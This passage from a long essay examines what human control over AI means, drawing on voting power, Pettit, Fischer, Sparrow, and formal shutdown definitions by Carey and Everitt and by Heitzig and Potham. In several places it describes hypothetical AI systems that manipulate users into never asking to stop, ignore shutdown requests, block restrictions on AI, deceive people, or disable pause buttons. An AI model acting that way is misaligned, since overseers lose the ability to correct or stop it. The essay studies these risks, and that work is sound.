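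A large minority of the votes can give its holder no power. *Calculating Power*, a teaching text, gives the example of a county board whose six districts had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, with 58 needed to win. Any two of the three largest districts could win together, but none of them could win with only the three smaller ones. North Hempstead, the fourth largest, had 18% of the votes, but no coalition needed them to win. By the same logic, humans who are promised that they will keep a fifth of the votes, or a fifth of the shares in a company, may still have no power.

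Suppose the two voters with 49 votes each are human groups and the voter with 2 is an AI system. Humans hold 98% of the votes, but the AI has a third of the power. It would lose this power if the human groups always voted together. If they agreed nine times out of ten, the AI's vote would matter only in the remaining tenth of cases, giving it a decisiveness of 0.1. The standard calculation ignores such patterns because it assumes that each voter chooses independently, with equal odds of voting either way. It describes the power the rules give each voter before anyone knows what the voters want.

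These numbers show that the example of 99 human groups facing one AI is incomplete. Even if each group matches the AI's strategy and keeps its resources, the AI can have much more influence than its 1% share suggests when the groups are divided and its support decides which side wins.

Individual decisiveness is also a poor guide to what a group can do. In an election where 1,000,001 voters each toss a fair coin, one vote has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of changing the result, yet together the voters determine it completely. A voter can also get the result they want without being decisive, as nearly everyone on the winning side of a landslide does.

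### Influence that imposes a direction

Philip Pettit distinguishes influence from control in *On the People's Terms*, a book about democracy. In one of his examples, which Ingham (2015) cites in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, someone stands in the middle of a junction waving their arms and causes chaos. This person influences the traffic but doesn't control it. A police officer in the same place does control it, because the officer's signals impose a pattern on the traffic.

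In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) applies the distinction between influence and control to government. He argues that people control the state only if their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Each person must share in this influence, and it must be effective and not depend on someone else's willingness to allow it. Direction is a separate requirement, since elections that regularly changed government policy but did so at random would give voters influence without control.

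"Steering" here means influence that moves the outcome in a direction the person or group has set. If people are steering and their aims changed, the outcome would move towards the new ones. A person waving their arms at traffic fails this test, because if they decided the traffic should go north instead of south, they would only cause a different kind of chaos.

The five towns hold all the influence over their water, but they aren't steering the total, as a small change to the example shows. So far, a town has gained 3 by drawing heavily, but now the gain varies with how much the towns want extra water. A town still loses only 1 from its own heavy draw, so a town deciding for itself draws heavily whenever the gain is more than 1. If all five draw heavily, each loses 5, so they would agree to do this only if the gain were more than 5.

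| Gain from a heavy draw | What each town does alone | Result for each | What all five would agree to do | Result for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Draws heavily | 1 | Draw heavily | 1 |
| 3 | Draws heavily | −2 | Draw lightly | 0 |
| 0.5 | Draws lightly | 0 | Draw lightly | 0 |

Suppose the towns come to care less about extra water, so that the gain falls from 6 to 3. They would now all prefer that everyone draw lightly, but the total doesn't change. If the gain falls further, to 0.5, every town pumps less. The outcome does eventually respond to the towns' wishes, but not while their separate interests conflict with their common one. Under a binding agreement, it would change as soon as the gain fell below 5.

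The word "towards" is essential to the test. An outcome is responsive to people's wishes if it would change when those wishes changed, but Ingham shows that it can change in the wrong direction. Ingham criticizes Pettit's model of how a democracy could achieve popular control, in which citizens argue about policy and gradually discover principles they all accept. The government may then choose only policies that comply with those principles.

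Ingham constructs a case with two citizens and three policies, here called A, B and C. Their principles rule out different policies:

| Principle | Policies it allows |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | A, B, C |
| Equal opportunity | A, B |
| Merit | B |
| Helping the worst-off | A |

The first citizen accepts efficiency and equal opportunity. The second accepts both of these and merit. Since they share only efficiency and equal opportunity, the government may choose A or B. The government likes C best and B least, so it chooses A, which the second citizen considers unacceptable.

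Then the second citizen gives up merit and equal opportunity and comes to believe in helping the worst-off, so A is now the only policy this citizen finds acceptable. But efficiency is the only principle the two citizens still share, and it allows C, so the government switches from A to C. The second citizen's change of view in favour of A has therefore led the government to drop it.

Ingham proves that the problem extends beyond this example. In Pettit's model, either the government sometimes responds in this perverse way or one citizen dictates policy. The theorem doesn't cover every possible democracy, but it shows that evidence that policy changes with public opinion is not enough to establish that the public is steering it.

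The test also needs a time limit. If a government takes 40 years to act on a change in public opinion, the public may be steering it over a century but not over the life of one parliament.

### The objection that humans never steered

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen responded to *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" If humans never had control, AI can't take it from them. Chin and colleagues trace the same argument to a 2021 work.

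Much in history supports Cowen's doubt. Farming, for example, spread over thousands of years and brought landlords, taxes and armies, though nobody chose this combination for humanity. Societies that farmed could feed more people and displace those that didn't, so even people who preferred the older way of life had trouble keeping it.

Cowen refers to the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks culture is changing in ways no one is directing. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk by Hanson. According to Hanson, selection between species matters more for adaptation than selection within them, and the same is true of cultures. When the world had many small cultures, those with harmful customs tended to die out or lose ground. Over the last few centuries, these cultures have merged into far fewer, and there is less war and famine to weed out the failures.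 Customs now change within a few large cultures, and little prevents harmful changes.

In Hanson's account, humans weren't steering even when cultural change went well. Selection between cultures kept them viable, much as natural selection gave birds wings without any bird planning them. That selection has since weakened, and people have not replaced it with deliberate choices.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) responds to Cowen in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He agrees that no single entity was ever in control, but argues that human preferences and decisions, though very unequally weighted, still shaped outcomes more than anything else. Rulers and companies needed people to work, fight and obey, and people could admit a mistake and replace a system that failed them badly enough.

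Cowen's question doesn't undermine the first part of this reply, which is about humans' share of influence, because a group can lose influence that it never managed to coordinate. If AIs made most of the decisions that humans make now, humans' share would have fallen even if nobody had been steering the outcome before.

The second part is a claim that people can steer the outcome to a limited extent. If they can remove a system that starves them, their wishes affect the outcome in extreme cases, even if they don't the rest of the time. The historical record on this is also mixed. Mowshowitz points out that dictators have held whole countries for long periods even though they depended on their subjects' labour. Sometimes people could correct the mistake only after decades, and many died before they had the chance.

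Cowen also gives reasons to expect things to go well. He argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite to exploit ordinary people, and AIs in China and the United States seem no more likely to collude. He expects ownership of AI to be fairly decentralised, with lasting checks and balances. Mowshowitz replies that the danger described in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require AIs to collude, and that AIs competing with each other wouldn't be in charge either.

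Checks and balances can stop any one party from dominating, which matters a great deal to the people it would have dominated, but they don't supply a direction. Power in the five towns is perfectly balanced, which is partly why nobody can stop the heavy drawing.

### The ozone layer

The repair of the ozone layer is a good counterexample to the claim that humans have never steered anything as a species. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

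When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs. As evidence of harm grew, they decided in 1990 to end production of these gases by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Production fell as the targets tightened.

To say that governments steered the outcome, we also need some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs and found that it would have lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. In the real world, a scientific panel backed by the United Nations reported in 2023 that the ozone layer was on course to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The comparison relies on a model, but it is close to the test that the five towns fail, because people came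 to want something different and the outcome moved towards it.

Governments have also corrected a later deviation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used data from monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then cracked down on illegal production, and global emissions fell again within a couple of years.

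The treaty worked partly by changing what each country gained from cheating. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and rich members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to other chemicals. The equivalent for the five towns would be a penalty for drawing heavily. A heavy draw gives a town 2 more than a light one, so any certain penalty above 2 would make every town draw lightly, even if each still cared only about itself. The towns would have to agree on the penalty and have it enforced. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a response to Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that aligned AI could increase people's effective control of their situation, but people disagree about whether it would help rivals reach agreements of this kind.

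CFCs were an unusually easy problem because a few companies made most of them and substitutes were available within a few years. In 1992 governments also set out to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half, because fossil fuels have far more producers and users than CFCs did and cost much more to replace.

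## Control that is exercised and control that could be exercised

Governments could cut carbon dioxide emissions much faster than they are. One reader may conclude that humanity controls how warm the climate gets and is using that control badly, because this reader counts an unused ability as control. Another may count only control that already has an effect, and so take the failure to cut emissions faster as evidence that humanity does not control how warm the climate gets.

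Exercised control is control that is producing the present outcome. Whoever set an office thermostat to 20°C exercises control for as long as the device follows that setting. Reserve control is an unused ability to change the outcome. A new tenant who is happy with 20°C and leaves the dial alone has reserve control. If the dial has come loose from the mechanism behind it, turning it does nothing, and the tenant has control only on paper, through any right the lease grants to choose the temperature.

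The office is at 20°C in all these cases, so a visitor couldn't tell them apart by measuring the temperature. The difference appears only when somebody wants a different temperature.

### The driver and the instructor

Philosophers separated exercised from reserve control while arguing about blame. Most of them used to accept that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, attacked this principle with an imaginary case. Black wants Jones to do something. He could force Jones to do it, by hypnosis or by tampering with his brain, but would rather not intervene unless he has to, so he waits to see what Jones will decide. Jones decides for his own reasons to do exactly what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt argues that Jones is still fully responsible, even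 though he could not have done otherwise, because Black had no effect on what happened.

John Martin Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) gives a version in which Black is a neurosurgeon who has put a device in Jones's brain. A computer monitors Jones through the device and will make him vote for Ronald Reagan if he shows any inclination to vote for Jimmy Carter. Jones votes for Reagan on his own.

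Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's conclusion about blame. Black has to rely on a sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign is infallible, something had already determined the decision, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign can be wrong, Jones could have decided otherwise. But the example can still separate two kinds of control, even if it doesn't settle the question of blame.

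Fischer's *Precis of My Way* (2010) calls these two kinds of control guidance control and regulative control, and explains them with a car. A driver who steers right has guidance control, and a driver who could also have steered left has regulative control as well. If the steering is broken so that the car would go right whichever way the wheel is turned, a driver who turns right, unaware of the fault, still guides the car but could not have guided it anywhere else. Guidance control also requires that the decision come from the driver's own thinking and that this thinking respond to reasons, so a driver under hypnosis would not have it.

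In a 1998 book on responsibility, Fischer and Mark Ravizza used the example of a car with two sets of controls, as in a driving school. The learner steers right. The instructor also wants the car to go right and would take over if the learner tried to go left, but never needs to.

The learner exercises control of this car because the learner's decisions move it, but has no reserve control because the car would have gone right whatever the learner decided. The instructor has done nothing to the car but could have sent it left, so the instructor has reserve control and the outcome depends on the instructor's wishes.

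This assumes the instructor is awake and the second set of pedals works. Fischer's *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997) discusses similar conditions in examining when people are responsible for failing to do something. In one case, John sees a child struggling in the sea and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John may be to blame for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

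Fischer also discusses two cases by the philosopher Alison McIntyre. In both, a forest ranger decides not to light a backfire, which would stop a forest fire by burning the trees in its path. In the first, the ranger's petrol has leaked away and the matches are wet, so an attempt would have failed. In the second, the equipment works, but a neurologist is monitoring the ranger and would have blocked any decision to use it.

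A driving instructor can lose reserve control because the brake pedal is disconnected, or because the learner is so reassuring that the instructor will never reach for the pedal, even though it works.

### An AI in one of the seats

Suppose an AI is in the driver's seat and its human overseer is in the instructor's. The AI makes the decisions, and the human has reserve control if they are watching, understand what is happening and can intervene in time. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had working controls and was physically able to stop the car, but had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

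In the reverse case, human ministers make every decision in a country, but an AI that runs their ministries would block any attempt to restrict AI. The ministers never make such an attempt, so the AI never steps in. They exercise as much control as ministers do in any country today, but they have no real choice about whether to restrict AI. The minutes of their meetings could be identical to those of a government that was free to restrict it.

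A record of human decisions that no AI has overruled is weak evidence that humans could exercise control if an AI resisted. A decision that took effect even though the AI had some reason to resist it would be better evidence. Even that might mislead, since an AI could let minor decisions stand and resist only the ones that threatened its position.

### Four meanings of "humans could take back control"

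People often say that humans could take back control from AI systems if they needed to. "Could" may stand for any of four claims:

1. The law permits it.
2. It is physically possible.
3. Enough people could coordinate on it.
4. They would want to do it when it mattered.

Legal permission doesn't make something physically possible. A court can order a leaked film removed from the internet while copies remain on thousands of computers that no one can find. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) mentions a similar difficulty with AI. If a system has already passed its work to other agents, its owner still has the right to shut it down, but doing so achieves little because the work continues.

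A large group can be physically able to do something even when its members have no way to coordinate. On 21 December 1989, a crowd that the Romanian government had assembled in Bucharest to cheer Nicolae Ceaușescu began to boo him. He fled by helicopter the next day. A crowd of the same size would have been physically able to boo him a year earlier, but each person would have expected to be the only one booing and to go to prison for it.

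People may also not want to exercise control, even when they could coordinate to do so. British monarchs can legally refuse to approve an act of parliament, which requires no coordination because only one person has to act. None has refused since 1708. With AI, reluctance could be reasonable. Carey and Everitt note that suddenly switching off a system that ran an electricity network might be dangerous. The people who depended on it could agree that they had given it too much power and still prefer to leave it on.

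Motive also depends on information. People who don't know that something is wrong won't try to correct it, even if they are able to and would want to.

Anyone who relies on reserve control needs the last three claims to be true. The first claim, about the law, matters less because people sometimes take control illegally, as revolutionaries do. But anyone who expects to regain control lawfully needs all four. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

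The claims can also stop being true at different times. A city might keep the legal right to run its water network by hand long after the last engineers who knew how had retired. Nothing would happen when the ability was lost, so the city might discover the loss only when it needed to run the network that way.

### What a group can guarantee

Game theorists call a coalition effective for an outcome if its members can guarantee that outcome by acting together, whatever everyone else does.

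In the five-town example, a single town can guarantee itself only −2, because its four neighbours might all draw heavily. Allowing for the worst case in the same way gives these results for larger coalitions:

| Towns acting together | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average result they can guarantee themselves | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Two or three towns acting together can't guarantee themselves any more than a town acting alone. Four can guarantee −1 each by drawing lightly, but the fifth town can then draw heavily and end up with 2. Only all five together can guarantee 0 for everyone.

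If a rule lets a majority bind all the towns, any three can order everyone to draw lightly, so three are enough to guarantee 0 for all five. Suppose each town independently has a 90% chance of supporting the limit. All five will support it only 59% of the time, but at least three will do so 99% of the time. The rule makes people's reserve control much easier to use without changing the pumps or the AIs that run them.

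As in the earlier example of majority voting, the three could also use the rule to exploit the other two. So the claim that "humans could change this" may be true because some humans could impose a change on others.

Effectiveness describes what a coalition could do if it formed, whether or not it ever does. The five towns might not trust each other enough to sign an agreement, or might never meet. Together they would still be effective for 0, just as Romanians were able to fill the square in Bucharest a year before they did.

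Each member of a group can be free to do something that the members are not free to do together. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave an example in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Any of them can use it to leave, but the door will lock for good after one person goes through. As long as nobody tries to leave, each of the ten is free to go because the other nine are not using the key, but they are not free to all go. Cohen was writing about workers, each of whom might escape wage labour by opening a small shop, but only because most of the others did not try.

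The five towns are in a similar position. If every town is drawing lightly, any one of them can get 2 by switching to a heavy draw, but they can't all get 2. Cohen's argument also applies to people who want to avoid AI. Suppose AI systems do most medical work and a few human doctors remain. Any patient who insists on a human doctor can have one, because hardly anybody insists. If everyone did, most would have to go without. So each person could be free to opt out of AI medicine even though humanity as a whole was not.

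### Power that nobody uses

If humans can have control in reserve, so can AI systems. Philip Pettit, whose account of democratic control requires people's influence to impose a direction, has also argued that unused power can make people unfree. On his view, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning at its own pleasure and without having to take account of the other's interests, even if it never does. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) recounts Pettit's example of a bridled horse that wanders wherever it likes, but only for as long as its rider allows it.

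In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023) applies this distinction to a superintelligent AI that cares about people. The title is a response to AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks a pet is unfree even if its owner is kind, because everything it enjoys depends on the owner's continued goodwill.

Sparrow considers two replies. The first is that the AI could ask people what they wanted and do it, like a civil service. But a government that listens to its citizens is compatible with their freedom only if they can also stop it when it fails to persuade them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence. The second is that engineers might guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that the AI could still harm people if it wanted to,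 and that this is enough for domination. Only an AI incapable of acting against people's interests would leave them free. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one, and adds that fixing its motives permanently would be dangerous if its idea of people's interests later turned out to be wrong.

Bales distinguishes potential domination, in which AI systems merely have illegitimate power over people, from active domination, in which they use it. Bales thinks there would fairly clearly be potential domination if AI systems ran armies and economies and were much more capable than humans. This isn't quite certain, because AI systems that cared about people might build institutions to restrain the ones that didn't.

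Many people would object that unused power harms nobody, because if an AI never interferes, everyone's life goes exactly as it would have if the AI couldn't interfere. Sparrow attributes this attitude to the idea of negative liberty, that people are free as long as nobody actually prevents them from doing what they want. Part of Sparrow's reply is that even unused power has consequences. People who know that somebody could ruin them try to please that person and find it hard to make plans, as employees with a capricious boss will recognise.

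These harms arise only if people know about the AI's power or at least suspect it. If they suspected nothing, they wouldn't flatter the AI or worry about what it might do. Sparrow would still call them unfree, but that claim would depend entirely on Pettit's definition of freedom, and a critic could accept the definition and ask why this kind of unfreedom matters.

Luck raises the case of a perfectly good God, who could also interfere in people's choices and whom they could not resist or remove. If Sparrow's argument works, nobody should want even this God to exist, so anyone who would welcome such a God must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck adds that Pettit himself once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a state without domination. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck concludes that losing some freedom need not be bad if it is lost to an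 agent that tries to give people as much freedom as possible while remaining able to interfere for the right reasons.

The comparison offers limited reassurance because Luck's God is perfectly good by definition, whereas people would have to judge an AI's goodness from its training and behaviour. If they judged wrongly, they could not correct the mistake. People therefore have a reason to care about unused power even if they reject Pettit's theory of freedom.

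The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised a different objection in 2017. He argued that nobody could be free from domination in Pettit's sense, because a large enough group of any person's fellow citizens could always interfere with that person if they acted together. One could answer that a scattered crowd has no such power until it can organise. This answer is weaker for AI systems, since thousands of copies of one system might coordinate in seconds.

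Whatever the right view of freedom, the same standard should apply to humans and AI systems. Someone reassured by an off switch that nobody has ever pressed is counting unused power as control, so they can't dismiss an AI's power over people just because the AI hasn't used it. If the AI could disable the switch at any moment but hasn't done so, the humans have an off switch only as long as the AI leaves it alone, much as Pettit's horse has the run of the field. They don't have reserve control, even if this does them no harm.

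### Two formal definitions

Carey and Everitt try to define human control precisely enough to prove theorems about it. They study one AI system and one human who can ask it to shut down. Their example is a chatbot that its developers trained to keep people talking. The chatbot could defeat its user by steering the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or by ignoring the request and opening a new chat window. Carey and Everitt set three conditions:

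- Obedience: if the human asks the system to shut down, it certainly will, together with any other agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be better off with one.
- Caution: the human can expect a shutdown to leave them no worse off than some neutral level, which Carey and Everitt set at 0.

McIntyre's forest rangers fail in the first two ways. Wet matches are like a disobedient system, because trying to use them achieves nothing. The neurologist is like a system that undermines vigilance, because the attempt is never made. Carey and Everitt prove that if all three conditions hold, the human's expected result is at least 0.

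They also explain why it isn't enough for an AI to shut down at the right times. Suppose half of a chatbot's users gain 1 from talking to it, half lose 1, and anyone who shuts it down gets 0. If the chatbot doesn't influence its users' judgement and obeys them, they gain ½ on average, because the users who would lose switch it off. Users also gain ½ on average from a chatbot that tricks them into asking for the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they ask.

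The two differ if the users' wishes change. Carey and Everitt consider a human to be really in control if the system would still obey after the human changed their mind. If users came to care only about having the chatbot obey them, the second chatbot would give them −1, which is worse than a shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that a system passes this test exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance, as long as the change of mind doesn't make the human less vigilant.

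A system can pass the test by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant human has no reason to ask for a shutdown that would be disastrous. The condition of caution is meant to rule this out. In the five towns, caution fails without any scheming by the AIs, which competition between the towns has made indispensable. Suppose a light draw stands for switching off a town's AI. A town that switches off its AI while its four neighbours draw heavily goes from −2 to −4. Each AI is obedient, and each town is vigilant, since it would only lose by switching off alone. But −4 is well below the neutral level, so the condition of caution is not met.

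The definition requires unbroken vigilance, which in practice could mean constant supervision. Yet it would allow an AI to manipulate its user into giving it more computing power if the AI also cured cancer, because the user would be better off overall. It covers only one human and a single request to shut down, so it doesn't address whether a group could agree to make that request. Building a system to satisfy the conditions directly would require complete knowledge of what the human values, and Carey and Everitt concede that a designer with that knowledge could simply build an AI to pursue those values.

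Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how much reserve control people have. They imagine a robot that tries to increase human power without guessing what anyone actually wants. For each goal a person might have, the robot estimates the probability *p* that the person would reach it. In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, the robot then squares each probability, adds up the squares and takes the logarithm to base 2:

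power = log₂(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

The result is in bits. Someone who can choose between two outcomes and be sure of getting either has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and someone with eight such options has 3. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes the person can reliably achieve. If a person can only choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different goals, they can reach any of the four goals with a probability of at most ½. The squares add up to 1, so the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

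The robot must also weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham give each person with *W* bits a score of 2 to the power of −*W*, and the robot tries to keep the total score low. A person with 1 bit scores ½ and a person with 0 bits scores 1, so taking away somebody's last choice between two options adds ½ to the total. The robot would not do this to give more power to another person who already has at least 1 bit, because that person's score is at most ½ and can never reach 0, so the gain would always be smaller than the loss.

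In a small simulation, a locked door stood between a human and the place the human wanted to reach. A robot had no information about where that place was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way.

The measure counts only what people could achieve, so it does not capture exercised control. It also counts some power that Pettit would not, because the robot calculates each probability assuming that it will follow its actual plans. An option that exists only because the robot keeps helping therefore counts in full. Heitzig and Potham partly address this by giving the robot a reason to make binding commitments that people can rely on. They also suggest making it assume a small chance that it will one day start to act at random or even against human power, which would discourage it from making people dependent on it.

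The formula also doesn't measure joint control, because it gives a number for each individual. Suppose the only goals that count are drawing water lightly and drawing it heavily. If each of the five towns has its own pump, each can be sure of achieving either goal and has 1 bit. A binding agreement to draw lightly leaves each town with 0 bits, although it is the only arrangement in which the five set the total together. Adding other goals, such as a full water source, could reverse this result, so the result depends heavily on who chooses the goals.

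*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) discusses a similar measure and suggests that it could also serve as a limit. An AI would pursue some other aim as long as people's long-term power never fell below its starting level, although there might be no course of action that met this condition. The paper advises against fully maximising the measure, because it will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

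Heitzig and Potham found several ways their own robot might act that people would dislike. It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if the truth would make them worse at reaching their goals. If it had both a pause button and a button that destroyed it, it would usually disable the second and leave the first working, because it couldn't help anyone once destroyed. If it estimated that its help was valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too.

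## Getting the outcome one wants and being its author

The engineer's valves stopped the five towns from drawing heavily, which was the result each town would have wanted. But the towns got it by luck, because the engineer consulted nobody and would have fitted the same valves even if every town had opposed it.

The towns could have got the same water level in two other ways. If the engineer had asked around and fitted the valves only because most towns wanted a limit, the outcome would have been responsive to their wishes. If the towns had met, argued and ordered the valves themselves, they would have been the authors of the limit, because it would have come from their own judgement and decision.

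### Luck and power

The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished luck from power in "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980). *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes his definitions. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. Success is the sum of the two. Power depends on how much opposition a person can overcome, so it doesn't grow because other people happen to want the same things. If Mexico gets its way more often than Costa Rica because its interests coincide more often with those of the United States, it is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

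Luck of this kind can last. The political scientist Keith Dowding calls a group systematically lucky if, because of how society is organised, it gets what it wants without acting. One of his examples is the owners of capital, who often get favourable policies without asking for them because governments that want to be re-elected avoid harming the economy. Lukes and Haglund object that owners constrain politicians simply by going about their business, and that chance can't explain an advantage that recurs year after year. This advantage is smaller in Scandinavia than elsewhere, which suggests that it depends on political choices.

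People looked after by a kind and all-powerful AI would be systematically lucky in Dowding's sense. For Dowding, a group has power, rather than just luck, if it can respond when someone challenges its interests. If the AI treated people well because it expected trouble from them otherwise, they would have some power even if they never used it. If it did so only because of how its developers had trained it, everyone who had no say in the training would be relying on luck.

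### What a voting score can detect

The economists Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano study Barry's distinction in voting in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations* (2005). A voter is successful if the result is the one they voted for, and decisive if changing their vote would also have changed the result. They argue that measuring either success or decisiveness requires knowing the voting rule and the probability of each pattern of votes.

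Suppose the five towns decide by majority vote whether to limit their drawing, and each is equally likely to want a limit or not, whatever the others want. A town is decisive when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible patterns, or 0.375 of the time. It then always gets its way. In the remaining 0.625 of cases its vote makes no difference, and the result matches its wishes half the time by chance. Its success is therefore 0.375 + ½ × 0.625 = 0.6875. For a voter with decisiveness *d*, the same reasoning gives:

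success = *d* + ½(1 − *d*) = ½ + ½*d*

Barry's wording divides the total differently. If "not trying" means staying at home while a coin toss breaks any tie, a town gets what it wants half the time without trying, so its luck is 0.5 and voting adds 0.1875. On Laruelle and Valenciano's definitions, the town is decisive with probability 0.375 and successful without being decisive with probability 0.3125. Both pairs add up to 0.6875.

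Because of this formula, some specialists came to regard success and decisiveness as the same quantity measured on two scales. In *Success versus decisiveness*, Laruelle, Valenciano Llovera and Martínez Rico (2004) prove that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. If each town independently has a 90% chance of supporting the limit, it gets the result it wants about 90% of the time but is decisive only about 5% of the time. If the towns always agree, each town always gets the result it wants but is never decisive.

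An average can also hide which side a rule favours. Suppose the towns share an AI, and switching it off requires all five to agree. If each town votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, a town that wants the AI off gets its way only when the other four agree, or 1 time in 16. A town that wants it left on always gets its way. The formula gives the correct average, about 0.53, but a town that wants the AI off has a much smaller chance than that.

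Laruelle and colleagues think voters should usually care more about success than about decisiveness, since it matters more to get the right result than to have been crucial to it. But a voter could have both without ever voting. Imagine an AI that reads every town's wishes perfectly and does whatever the majority wants:

| How the region decides | Chance that a town gets what it wants | Chance that changing one town's wishes changes the result | Do the towns decide? |
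|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| An AI reads the towns' wishes and follows the majority | 0.6875 | 0.375 | No |
| The towns vote | 0.6875 | 0.375 | Yes |

The scores depend only on which results go with which wishes. They separate the coin from the other two arrangements, and so distinguish luck from responsiveness, but they can't distinguish responsiveness from authorship. Anyone who prefers the vote to the mind-reading AI therefore needs a reason other than these scores.

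### What authorship adds

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as "part author" of their own life. A person can only be part author because they don't choose their parents or the century they are born in. Raz thought autonomy requires the ability to make and carry out plans, a decent range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To show why options matter, he imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear, but none of his choices would shape his life.

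Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, apply Raz's idea to politics. They point out that approving of your life doesn't make you its author. Someone whose partner was picked by lottery may be delighted with a partner they didn't choose. At a minimum, authorship requires that a person's choices help cause what happens.

This minimum isn't enough to separate the vote from the mind-reading AI, because the towns' wishes cause the result in both cases. But Lovett and Zuehl also require that the result express people's intentions, and a wish is not yet an intention, since people want many things that they decide against. A town might want extra water but decide to support a limit after thinking about its neighbours. An AI that acted on the wish would skip the town's decision. If the AI instead asked each town for its decision and carried out the majority's, it would just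 be counting votes, and the towns would be authors again. So authorship doesn't require people to count the votes or run the pumps themselves.

Lovett and Zuehl argue that citizens can be joint authors of a policy if it expresses intentions they share, even though each controls only their own vote. Similarly, a band member who wanted a different chorus is still one of the song's authors if the band agreed to settle the matter by vote. The comparison is imperfect because citizens can't leave a country as easily as musicians can leave a band. Lovett and Zuehl also accept that deep disagreement makes joint authorship less complete, and they think citizens who ignore politics, or vote without understanding it, miss much of the value of joint authorship. By that standard, a parliament that approved AI-written laws it didn't understand would be at best a minor author of them.

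Lovett and Zuehl support their view with an imaginary algorithm, supplied by a reliable god, that turns a description of social conditions into perfectly just laws. They think a country that replaced its parliament with this algorithm would lose something valuable, even if the better laws made the change worthwhile. But the algorithm responds to social conditions and not to what people want, so citizens would lose responsiveness as well as authorship, and the example doesn't isolate the value of authorship. Citizens would keep responsiveness with the mind-reading AI, so anyone who still regretted the change would either regret losing authorship or distrust the AI. Many people would probably mind this change less than a switch to the algorithm.

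The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that authorship explains why democracy matters. "Rule Over None I" (2014) distinguishes an interest in correspondence, which is met when political decisions match what a person wants or judges best, from an interest in influence, which is met only when the person's own choice affects those decisions. A dictator who shared all your opinions would give you correspondence without influence. "Rule Over None II" (2014) bases the case for democracy on equality, rather than on giving people what they want or making them self-governing. Kolodny argues that people have a claim not to stand below others in a social hierarchy, and that equal votes help to prevent this.

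The god's algorithm is partly an answer to Kolodny. Everyone under it is equally powerless, so if equality were all that mattered, the citizens should have no complaint. Kolodny might accept this conclusion. According to Lovett and Zuehl, Kolodny thinks even an old constitution that binds the living is objectionable only for its effects. But a superintelligent AI with its own aims would be more like a ruler than a constitution, and its subjects would all stand below it even if they were equal to one another. People could therefore object to its rule on Kolodny's grounds without caring about authorship.

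### Tracking and tracing

Similar questions arise about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, where the practical worry is that a machine may kill someone and nobody will be responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven build on Fischer and Ravizza's account of a driver's guidance control to propose two conditions for human control of such systems.

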